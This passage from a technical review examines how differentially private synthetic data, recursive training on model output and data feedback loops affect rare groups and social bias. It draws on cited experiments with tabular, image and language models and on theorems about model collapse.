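Using a separate generator for each group adds noise to results for the whole population. When someone estimates an overall average from k separate group estimates, the error from noise can grow by a factor of about √k in the worst case, so nine groups could roughly triple it. The effect was smaller in practice. In a task that predicted whether people had jobs, separate generators changed accuracy by no more than 2% at ε = 1 or above, and Rosenblatt and colleagues saw clear harm only below ε = 0.1. Separating the groups also reduced the combined error across them for all three types of generator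 tested, although AIM sometimes did better without the separation.

These results are more favourable than those of Andrey and colleagues, who found that separate generators gave little or no benefit at ε = 1 with AIM. One likely reason is that Rosenblatt and colleagues mainly measured errors in the averages of single columns, which are easier to preserve than tables of two or three columns. Their method also needs public figures for the size of each group, which a single hospital may not have. Andrey and colleagues instead used 1% of the privacy budget to count the groups. At a total of ε = 1, those counts are typically off by about 140 people, which is 1.4% of a group of 10,000 but more than the entire size of a group of 100.

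### Private images from pretrained models

Recent experiments give little support for the hope that training a generator on public data first will help rare groups by leaving it less to learn from private records. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained an image generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then adapted it to two collections of real photographs without differential privacy, at ε = 10 and at ε = 1. The generated images had the same labels as the real ones, so every group kept its share of the data and only the quality of its images could suffer.

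They then trained classifiers to recognise each label and tested them on real photographs, using the same AUROC score as the census experiments. On FairFace, which has labels for race, gender and age, scores fell much more for rarer groups at ε = 10. The correlation between a group's share and its relative loss was −0.73. CelebA, which has 40 labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", showed no clear relationship at either budget.

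The relationship on FairFace also disappeared at ε = 1, but this is not evidence that strong privacy is fairer. The average AUROC fell from 0.87 without privacy to 0.60 at ε = 10 and 0.51 at ε = 1. Guessing would score 0.5, and at ε = 1 the classifiers did little better than that for both common and rare groups.

Even at ε = 10, factors other than group size mattered. People in their twenties and Latino people each made up more than 15% of FairFace, but the scores for both groups fell by over 20%. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise does more damage to features that take up little of the image, which would explain why it damaged eyeglasses and neckties in CelebA even though both were fairly common.

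### Private text from language models

Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, adapted a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to clinical notes from MIMIC-III. They trained classifiers on the model's synthetic notes to assign the ten most common diagnosis codes, then tested the classifiers on real notes. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Calculating F1 from all decisions pooled together gives more weight to common codes than averaging the ten codes' separate scores, which counts each code equally.

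| Training notes | F1, all decisions pooled | F1, average over codes | Gap between racial groups | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The gaps are differences in error rates, where zero means equal treatment. Privacy widened the gap between racial groups but barely changed the small gap between men and women. The score that weights every code equally fell the most, so performance probably dropped most on the less common diagnoses. When the task included only the three most common codes, the same privacy budget lowered each score by at most five points. A test limited to frequent cases would have made the private notes look almost as good as the real ones.

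*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast when it trained classifiers on synthetic versions of 1,268 European court cases to predict each case's country. When the synthetic text was made with differential privacy at ε = 8 rather than without it, accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.54. This could happen if the classifier still recognised the common countries but missed the rare ones.

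*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) measured how many records a private generator needs to learn something new, which neither earlier experiment shows. It used facts its models could not have seen, drawn from one collection of text about invented creatures and another of recent news. The researchers adapted a language model to each collection, had it write synthetic text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and tested the copy with questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a model with 4 billion parameters.

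| Training text | Creature facts in about 200 records | Creature facts in one record | News facts in at least 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Original | 96.4 | 5.0 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5 | 2.1 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 0.8 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Even without differential privacy, synthetic text preserved almost none of the facts from single records, so the added noise had little left to remove. The results for facts found in 200 records are more troubling, because ordinary synthetic text preserved almost all of them while private synthetic text lost most of them, even at ε = 100, which is a very weak guarantee. On the news questions, training on private text improved on no training only for facts with about 600 supporting records.

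Differential privacy does not require this loss. With 200 records and ε = 10, the factor e^(kε) is so large that the guarantee sets no practical limit. Counting the records that mention a given fact and adding Laplace noise would typically put the count of 200 off by only 0.14. The facts disappear because of how the private generators learn. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect the cause is DP-SGD's limit on how much each example can adjust the model, which would affect unfamiliar names and numbers more than familiar phrasing. A model they trained privately on the original text, with no synthetic text in between, did only slightly better, so most of the loss must occur before the generator writes anything.

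Private text can look convincing even when this happens. For the creature descriptions, overall similarity to the original text fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. The generator kept the style and structure of the descriptions but lost most of the details about particular creatures.

Another method, private evolution, doesn't train the generator on private records. A language model proposes texts, each private record votes for the proposals most similar to it, noise is added to the votes, and the model writes variations on the winners. But voting can't select a fact that no proposal contains. In *ContinuousBench*, a smaller model trained on text produced this way answered 0.2% of the creature questions correctly, compared with 1.0% before training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, rates private evolution lowest for private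 data that differs from what the language model already knows, but recommends it when the privacy budget is below 1 or private data is scarce. A small clinic with unusual patients could therefore follow the guide and choose a method that conveys little of what makes those patients unusual.

Some designers exclude rare texts on purpose. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that differential privacy allows a generator to produce something close to a rare text, as long as it would have been nearly as likely to do so without that text in the source data. They want to prevent this too. Their method represents each text as a point, with similar meanings close together, and keeps only regions that contain many points. It then adds noise to the average of each region and turns the result back into text.

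Bao and colleagues call a text infrequent if fewer than a chosen number of texts lie within a chosen distance of it. Depending on the dataset, between 20% and 90% of texts were infrequent under their settings, so by design, the method can skip most of a collection. This may suit a company that wants to know its users' most common complaints, but it would be a poor way to find complaints that only a few users have.

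Rare records may also receive less protection in practice. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attacker could tell from a synthetic dataset whether a particular text had been in the source. Without privacy noise, unusual texts were little or no easier to identify than random ones. Noise made both much harder to identify, but unusual texts were easier to identify than random ones at every privacy budget tested. Differential privacy allows this because it sets the same upper limit on everyone's risk but does not require actual risks to be equal. Someone with an unusual medical history can therefore be badly represented in the synthetic data and still face a higher risk of exposure than other patients.

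## Do rare cases survive when models train on model output again and again?

The rarest cases usually disappear within a few rounds when each model trains only on the previous model's output. This happens even without privacy noise and with a generator that copies its training data perfectly, because every round works from a finite sample. Keeping the original data and adding model output to it slows or stops the overall decline, but most of the evidence for this concerns average error, which can stay low while rare cases vanish.

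### Loss by chance alone

The simplest model of repeated training is repeated random sampling, with no neural network. Each round draws n items from a population divided into several categories, and each category's share of the sample becomes its share of the next round's population. Random sampling is the only source of error.

Suppose n is 1,000 and one category has a share of 1 in 1,000. Each item drawn has a 0.999 chance of belonging to some other category, so the chance that the draw includes nothing from this one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Its share is then zero, and no later draw can bring it back. If exactly one item from the category is drawn, its chance of disappearing in the next round is again 37%. The table gives the approximate chance that a category has disappeared when every round draws 1,000 items.

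| Starting share | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 18% | 82% |

Even so, each category's expected share never changes, because a category with share p makes up p of the next draw on average. Its growth in the runs where it survives offsets its loss in the runs where it vanishes. In the 2% of runs where the 1-in-1,000 category is still present after 100 rounds, it has grown to about 5% of the population on average.

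Variety does shrink on average. One way to measure it is the chance, D, that two items picked at random belong to different categories. To find D after another round, pick an item from the new draw, put it back, and pick again. With probability 1/n both picks are the same item, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they are two separate items from the old population, and they differ with probability D. The expected new value is therefore

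D′ = (1 − 1/n) · D

With n = 1,000, this measure falls by 1% in ten rounds and by less than 10% in a hundred. By the hundredth round, the 1-in-1,000 category is almost certainly gone. A general measure of diversity can therefore stay close to its starting value long after rare categories have disappeared.

If the rounds continue, D shrinks to zero and only one category remains. A category's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share, p, because its expected share stays at p and its final share can only be one or zero. If many chains of generators started from the housing survey's 70/30 split, about 70% of the chains would end with everyone in favour and 30% with everyone against, so average support across the chains would still be about 70%.

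Pure resampling therefore reduces variety without favouring any view on average. If models consistently drift towards the majority view across training chains, something else must be the cause, such as a tendency to choose the most probable answer.

Population geneticists call the same process the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe how gene variants vanish by chance. Drawing more items delays the end state but does not improve the odds for a case that appears only once. The chance that the next draw of n items misses such a case is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% whether n is a thousand or a trillion.

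This is a serious problem for text because many words and names occur only once. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) applies the mathematics to simple language models fitted to Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on how many distinct symbols remain after each round. Earlier theory showed only that one symbol would eventually be left, which could take on the order of a million rounds for a corpus this size.

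### A language model trained on its own text

Interest in the problem grew after *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The paper distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early model collapse, a model starts to lose information about the rare cases in the tail of the original data. In late model collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

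Shumailov and colleagues attribute the process to three kinds of error. Two are estimation and approximation errors, which also made the copies of minorities worse in a single round with tabular data. Only estimation error occurs in the resampling model. The third comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data. Each model's errors become part of the next model's training data.

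For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta that had already been trained on general text. They trained it further on Wikitext-2, divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They ran this process for nine rounds and repeated the whole experiment five times.

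Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On real articles, the model's perplexity was 115 before any training on Wikipedia and 34 after training on the real text. Models trained on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than 34, still well below 115. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse. Those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole improvement.

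Later models generated more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected if rare cases were disappearing. They also generated some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. An unusual passage in a late round can therefore be a new error rather than a surviving rare case, so counting unusual outputs would not show how much of the original range of rare cases remains.

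The generated text was repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition caused the decline. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling their perplexity. The models avoided repetition by writing less suitable continuations, and the next models learned from those.

Unlike pure resampling, the experiment generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one. This consistently favours common text, so rare cases are lost through the search method as well as by chance. The results therefore do not show how fast the tail would shrink if the models sampled words at their true probabilities.

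### Keeping quality at the expense of variety

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of favouring typical outputs. Many image generators have a setting that makes images look better by keeping them close to the most typical ones. The researchers trained chains of generators on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, with and without this setting. They measured quality by precision, the share of synthetic images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces.

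Without the adjustment, both precision and recall fell over five rounds. The faces also developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger each round. The photographs had no such pattern, so the generator must have added it. With the adjustment, precision rose but recall fell faster. By the tenth round, digits from the unadjusted chain were illegible, while those from the adjusted chain were still readable but had been reduced to practically one version of each digit.

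So a developer who looked only at the quality of individual images would prefer the chain that was losing variety faster. Measuring recall would show the developer the problem in this case, but recall counts every real image equally. If 1% of the photographs show a particular group, losing that group completely lowers recall by at most one percentage point.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied the supply of real data. Keeping a fixed set of real photographs in every round slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Adding enough new real data in every round stopped it, and the models settled at a level of quality that didn't depend on the first model's quality. In simulations with bell curves, a little synthetic data helped. But when the sampling favoured typical cases, the amount of synthetic data that developers could safely add did not keep growing as real data increased.

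Text shows a similar loss of variety. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) trained chains of six models on each of three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. Each model started as a fresh copy of OPT-350M. The first learned from human text, and each later model learned from the previous one's output. The table shows the percentage of three-word sequences that were distinct and a score for how much sentence structures differed.

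| Task and measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, distinct sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Summaries, sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Abstracts, distinct sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts, sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Stories, distinct sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories, sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |

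Much of the loss occurred before any model had trained on synthetic text. For stories, the share of distinct sequences fell by 26 percentage points between the human text and the first model's output, then by less than six points over the next five rounds. The sampling settings probably contributed. For each word, the models sampled from only the most probable options, up to a combined probability of 10% for summaries, 50% for abstracts and 90% for stories. At 10%, a model nearly always writes its most probable word.

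Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in creative tasks. Their figures for sentence structure support this, but between the first and sixth models the share of distinct sequences fell more for summaries and abstracts than for stories. The tasks also used different sampling settings, which makes them hard to compare.

Scientific abstracts often end with a link to the code or data. After a few rounds of training, the models overused this pattern, adding one invented link after another to the same abstract.

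Variety of meaning hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues suggest that synthetic data affects form more than content. Their measure cannot establish this for rare content, because it averages the distance between all pairs of texts. If one story in a thousand is about a subject that no other story mentions, losing it has almost no effect on the average. D in the resampling model has the same weakness.

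In the story task, Guo and colleagues then tried discarding the 20% of synthetic stories that a grammar-checking model rated lowest. This made the decline considerably worse, presumably because the model gave ordinary sentences higher ratings. In a separate test, they added human stories that had not been used to train any earlier model. These made up about a fifth of each training set but slowed the decline only slightly. Fresh data helped much more in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment on digits, but there it made up half of each training set.

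### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

In most of these experiments, each new model trained on little or none of the original data. Developers rarely work that way, because the old data still exists. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the training data with each model's output to adding that output to all earlier data, including the original.

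Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on real stories rose with every round when synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also gives later models more text to learn from, so the researchers also tested entirely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. Error still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, so part of the benefit of accumulation must come from keeping the original data.

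A calculation for linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs, helps explain the difference. Each round has m data points with random noise of variance σ². After k rounds, the expected error is

Replacing: σ²d / (m − d − 1) × k

Accumulating: σ²d / (m − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

When each round's data replaces the previous data, the round's noise adds in full to the earlier errors. When data accumulates, round i supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the estimate and 1/i² of the effect on squared error. After ten rounds, squared error is ten times its starting level under replacement but only 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting level. Accumulation is still worse than training on the real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes.

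These results concern average error. If a model starts with equal error on all cases, and its error then triples on 1% of them and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by just 2%. TinyStories is also an easy test of whether rare cases survive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the "real" data was already synthetic and probably contained few rare cases.

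Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw losses among rare features when they trained image generators on the CelebA photographs. In one setup, they kept the original photographs, including those with glasses, in the training data and added generated images each round. The generated faces still varied in major characteristics such as gender, but the generator no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

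In the resampling model, suppose a file has 1,000 records, one of which is a rare case, and each round adds 1,000 more, drawn in proportion to the file's current contents. The rare record never leaves the file, so the case cannot vanish. Its expected share stays at 1 in 1,000, though its eventual share is typically off by about 0.8 in 1,000. That is a large error for one case, but much better than the near-certain loss when each round replaces the file.

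Now suppose the generator never produces the rare case, either because its sampling settings exclude improbable outputs or because it cannot represent the case. Accumulation keeps the original record in the dataset, but that record is one in 10,000 after nine rounds and one in 100,000 after 99, which makes the case increasingly hard for a model to learn. Accumulation reliably protects rare cases only if the generator keeps producing them at roughly their true rate or developers give the original records extra weight.

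Developers may also train on a sample of the accumulated data because using all of it would cost too much. A rare case that remains in the full dataset can then be missing from one model's training sample, although a later sample may include it.

The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of large-scale training. Mixing natural text with web pages rephrased by a model caused no visible decline in performance, but textbook-style text written by a model produced signs of collapse. One plausible reason is that a model rephrasing a page about an obscure village can take the facts from that page, while a model writing a textbook must choose the subject itself and will probably choose a more familiar one. Most of the synthetic tokens in the Arcee Trinity corpus are rephrased web pages, which are safer by this account.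 However, the paper measured overall performance, so it does not show whether rephrasing preserves details that only one page contains.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes more than one in the same paper. The right-hand column below covers whether losing a single rare case, perhaps one person in a thousand, would count as collapse under each definition.

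| Definition of collapse | Would losing one rare case count? |
|---|---|
| Average error rises sharply | No |
| Average error rises at all | Yes, but the rise may be too small to detect |
| Average error grows without limit over the rounds | Rarely |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No |
| Error falls with more data at a different rate than for real data | Sometimes |
| A whole cluster of cases disappears or merges with another | Only if the rare cases form a cluster |
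| Rare cases disappear | Yes |
| Models produce cases that do not exist in the real data | No |

When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs and let synthetic ones accumulate, the distance between synthetic and real faces roughly doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted the increase as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

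Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the *Nature* paper and its 2023 preprint use the term "collapse". In the preprint's language experiment, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced, not because error grew endlessly or the tail vanished.

They make a similar objection to a theorem about bell curves. If someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed number of draws from the previous one, the curve's spread shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. The distance grows because the centre wanders at random, not because the shrinking spread removes the tails.

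Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, separate average error from variety even more clearly. They keep the centre of the bell curve fixed and re-estimate only its variance σ² from n draws per round. After T rounds, the expected squared error of the estimate is [(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]σ⁴. As T grows, this error increases without limit, yet the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches one. With 100 draws per round, a typical chain has lost about 60% of its variance after 100 rounds. The average over all chains has not changed, because a few chains have very large variance, so it does not show what happens in most chains.

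Schaeffer and colleagues argue that total collapse is too distant to matter. In the resampling model, they estimate that the expected time until only one category remains is proportional to n, the number of items drawn each round, times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. This formula works for two categories, but with many, the time levels off at about 2n rounds, because by then all the items in a draw usually descend from a single original item. Their conclusion still holds, since the stock of public text is around a quadrillion tokens and developers could train trillions of models before that happened. However, a fact that appears only once in the data can disappear in the first round.

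They expect average error to stay under control as data accumulates, but they also forecast that real rare cases will be lost, though they can't say how many or how quickly. To their knowledge, no one had connected the definitions that don't rely on average error to different ways of combining old and new data. The most reassuring finding in this field, that accumulating data prevents runaway error, therefore did not show whether rare cases survive.

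### How far the newer theorems protect the tail

The regression formula covers one simple kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a much more general result for models trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. They start with n real records and add n synthetic ones each round. If n is at least a certain power of the logarithm of the number of rounds T, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

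‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ C · √(log(4d/δ) / n)

Here θ* is the vector of true parameters, θ_T is the model's estimate after T rounds, d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The limit on the error does not grow with T. It applies even after so many rounds that real records make up a negligible share of the data.

The theorem gives some protection to rare cases. Under the same conditions, it limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model underestimates things that really occur, to about κ/n, where κ = C · log(4d/δ). Understating a case with true share q by a factor of ten adds about 1.4q to this divergence. The theorem therefore rules out an error this large for any case with more than about 0.7κ of the n real records, but not for rarer cases.

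It is unknown how many records that means in practice, because Barzilai and Shamir give no value for C. C depends partly on how much information the data contains about each parameter. If a parameter affects only a rare case, most records contain no information about it, so C can be large in models that represent rare cases separately. The theorem also assumes that some choice of parameters matches the real population exactly. The tabular generators that could not represent a minority's pattern would not meet this condition, nor would an image generator that cannot draw glasses.

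Barzilai and Shamir also show that accumulation alone is not enough. They construct families of models in which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, however large n is. In one example, the real data lies between 0 and 1, but the first model gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. There is a fair chance that one such value appears in the synthetic data. The second model can then fit a very narrow spike to that point, which makes the data look far more probable. The spike gets a substantial share of the second model's output, so a value that never occurred in the real data becomes common. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that these examples are artificial, and they think models whose output changes smoothly with their parameters are unlikely to behave this way.

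Xu and colleagues consider developers who have no access to the original data after the first round. Suppose each model estimates an average from n_t synthetic records in round t. The squared error is then proportional to

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

If every round uses the same number of records, the sum grows without limit. It stays finite if the number of records grows somewhat faster than linearly from round to round. For example, if the original dataset has n records and the synthetic dataset starts at 2n and doubles each round, the sum never exceeds 2/n. Biased estimates require even faster growth.

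Unlike most of the reassuring results, the one for drawing more items each round also holds well for rare cases, at least in the resampling model. If every round draws the same number of items, a case with one record in the source eventually either disappears or takes over the whole dataset. If the number doubles each round, that case has about an 80% chance of surviving forever, and a case with ten records is practically safe. Larger draws make the case likely to multiply early, and once it has many copies, it is much less likely to disappear by chance. Doubling becomes impractical over many rounds, since the twentieth synthetic dataset would be about a million times the size of the original, but it is a practical precaution for a chain of two or three. It would not help if the generator cannot produce the case at all.

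The theorems so far cover a single chain of models, but developers often train on the output of several. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They call a source stable if it never updates, as with a store of real data or a frozen model. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have had with the same amount of real data grows without limit as the rounds continue.

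Under these assumptions, whether a model collapses depends only on which sources it learns from, directly or through other models. A model collapses if none of those sources is stable. It also collapses if it learns from any model that no stable source reaches. In one example, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if real data makes up most of the fourth model's training set. A model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if everything it learns from traces back only to stable sources.

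Unlike the models in the accumulation results, these three discard their old data each round, so their errors keep growing and eventually overwhelm any fixed share of real data. A developer who buys text from several suppliers would therefore want to know what the suppliers' models trained on, as well as what share of the text is synthetic.

This condition does not protect rare cases either. Wu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression and similar estimators, where error means distance from the correct parameters, and a frozen model counts as stable no matter what it has failed to learn. If a frozen teacher never learned a minority dialect, a student that trains only on its output will not learn the dialect either, even though the student does not collapse by this definition. Xie and Hu describe recovery from collapse as nearly impossible in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*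 (2026). That is true for a model with no other source of data, but a developer who still has recordings of people speaking the dialect can add them to the next training set.

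## Does repeated training on synthetic data make social bias worse?

Repeated training on synthetic data makes social bias worse in many experiments, but in others the bias stays level, shrinks or changes direction. Random resampling leaves each group's expected share unchanged, so a steady rise in bias requires a cause that keeps acting in the same direction. The best understood cause is a generator that gives the more common answer even more often than its training data does.

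### How a majority grows

A setting called temperature controls how closely a language model's output follows the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word as often as its probability implies. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words, which tends to make text more coherent. If an option has learned probability pᵢ, a model sampling at temperature T produces it with probability

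qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. In the housing survey, 70% of people were in favour, so the odds were 70/30, or 2.33. At a temperature of 0.7, they become 2.33^(1/0.7), or 3.35, so 77% of the synthetic answers are in favour. If the next model learns that split perfectly and its operator uses the same temperature, the share rises to 85%, and then to 92% after a third round.

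| Temperature | In favour after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 66% | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 85% | 92% | almost 100% |

Larger samples would not help. Even with a billion answers per round, the figure would still reach 92% after three rounds. Even a small majority grows, and at a temperature of 0.7, a 51/49 split becomes about 80/20 after ten rounds.

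The formula is exact only when a single word determines the answer. A real opinion takes many words to express, and temperature affects each of them, so the shift could be larger or smaller. Beam search shifts answers in the same direction, and deterministic generation, which always picks the most likely next word, is the extreme case.

Mixing in human data limits the growth in bias but may still leave a large bias. If half of every training set comes from the original survey and half from the previous model, the share of the output in favour settles at about 86%. With a tenth from the survey, it settles at about 99%. In the *Nature* experiment on model collapse, keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the decline in quality, so an amount that protects quality may do little to preserve a minority opinion.

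### When bias stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such growth stops. In their example, some users of a website tag their own photographs, others let a model do it, and a developer later retrains the model on all the tags. Suppose it is impossible to tell from a photograph whether a female health worker is a nurse or a doctor, and 67% of these photographs are tagged "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely tag will choose "nurse" for every new photograph of a female health worker. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share tagged "nurse" rises to 83%.

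A model that instead tags a random 67% of the new photographs "nurse" keeps the share the same, but it will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always uses that tag.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias of the resulting model is always within some small error δ of the bias in its training data. Suppose people add m newly labelled examples each round and the model adds k. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never differs from the bias in the human data by more than

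(m + k)/m × δ

The formula comes from balancing the model's labels against people's labels. If the bias in the accumulated data is off by d, the next model's bias is off by at most d + δ, where δ is the error the model itself adds. The model labels a fraction k/(m + k) of the new examples, and people label the rest without error. The data stops drifting when the new examples are off by the same amount as the old ones, which means d = k/(m + k) × (d + δ). Solving this gives d = kδ/m, and adding δ gives the limit. If δ is one percentage point and the model labels 80% of new examples, the total error cannot exceed five points. If it labels half, the limit is two points.

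The result has several conditions:

- People must keep adding data at a steady rate, and their labelling habits must not change. With no new human data, m is zero and there is no limit.
- The mix of inputs must stay fixed. The model may tag photographs but must not influence which photographs people take.
- The method must be faithful for any labels that the fixed inputs might have, and its error must not grow as the dataset does.
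- The proof also assumes that each round draws a fresh dataset, whereas a real developer would keep the old records. Taori and Hashimoto expect this to matter little for large datasets.

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the idea on image classifiers. They began with 50,000 pictures, half of them dogs, and added 5,000 per round for about 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. These classifiers always gave their top answer, but classifiers that fit their training data very closely can still behave like samplers. Across ambiguous pictures, their answers vary in roughly the same proportions as the training labels.

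The second test used imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. Taori and Hashimoto chose activities in which 70% of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Given this initial error of 20 points, the formula allows an error of up to 100 points when the model labels 80% of new data, so it sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time. Stereotyping also increased in activities where men were the majority, with the model predicting "male" more often.

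For text, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences, some of them toxic. Beam search was much less stable than nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words up to a combined probability of 90%. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. Human text averaged 0.1.

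The toxicity results show that a trait can stay stable across rounds of training without having been fully inherited from the source data. About 23% of the human sentences were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's were, so more than a third of the original toxicity was lost before the rounds began. The figure then stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. People would welcome less toxicity, but a dialect or a religious opinion could become rarer in the same way.

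Taori and Hashimoto also made beam search behave more like sampling by training the model for five times as many steps so that it overfit. This cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the rate at which the model repeated memorised training text rose from 11% to 25%.

### Loops that start from balanced data

In the tagging example, a model changes only the labels. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes two more ways that a model can alter the data its successors learn from. A generator can replace the inputs with synthetic ones, which leads to model collapse. People whom a model serves badly may also stop using it, so newly collected human data contains fewer of them. Wyllie and colleagues call all three model-induced distribution shifts, and built chains of models in which the shifts could occur separately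 or together.

In the simpler chains, one fixed generator supplied the images and each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In the other chains, each generator also learned from the previous generator's images. The table shows the results for entirely synthetic training data. The digit images had artificial colours, which stood in for social groups.

| Images | Task and groups | Chain of classifiers | Chain of generators and classifiers |
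|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Digit below 5 or not, by colour | Accuracy fell 10–15% in 40 rounds and group gaps grew | Useless for training by round 15; one class took over |
| ColoredSVHN | Digit below 5 or not, by colour | Accuracy fell 10–15% in 40 rounds and group gaps grew | Useless by round 5; the majority group's favoured class reached 60% |
| CelebA | Rated attractive or not, by gender | Close to guessing from the start | Useless within 5 rounds; the minority group vanished |
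| FairFace | Gender, by race and age | Accuracy fell from 57% to guessing within 10 rounds and group gaps grew | Useless within 5 rounds; classes and groups stayed roughly balanced |

Starting with balanced data did not prevent unfairness. FairFace has similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, but the first generator failed to reproduce six of them adequately, and the classifiers in the first kind of chain eventually trained mainly on images of older white men. The bias appeared in the first round of copying, much as it did for minorities in the census experiments, and later rounds added to it. Wyllie and colleagues also varied the starting balance of the digit datasets and found that this had little effect.

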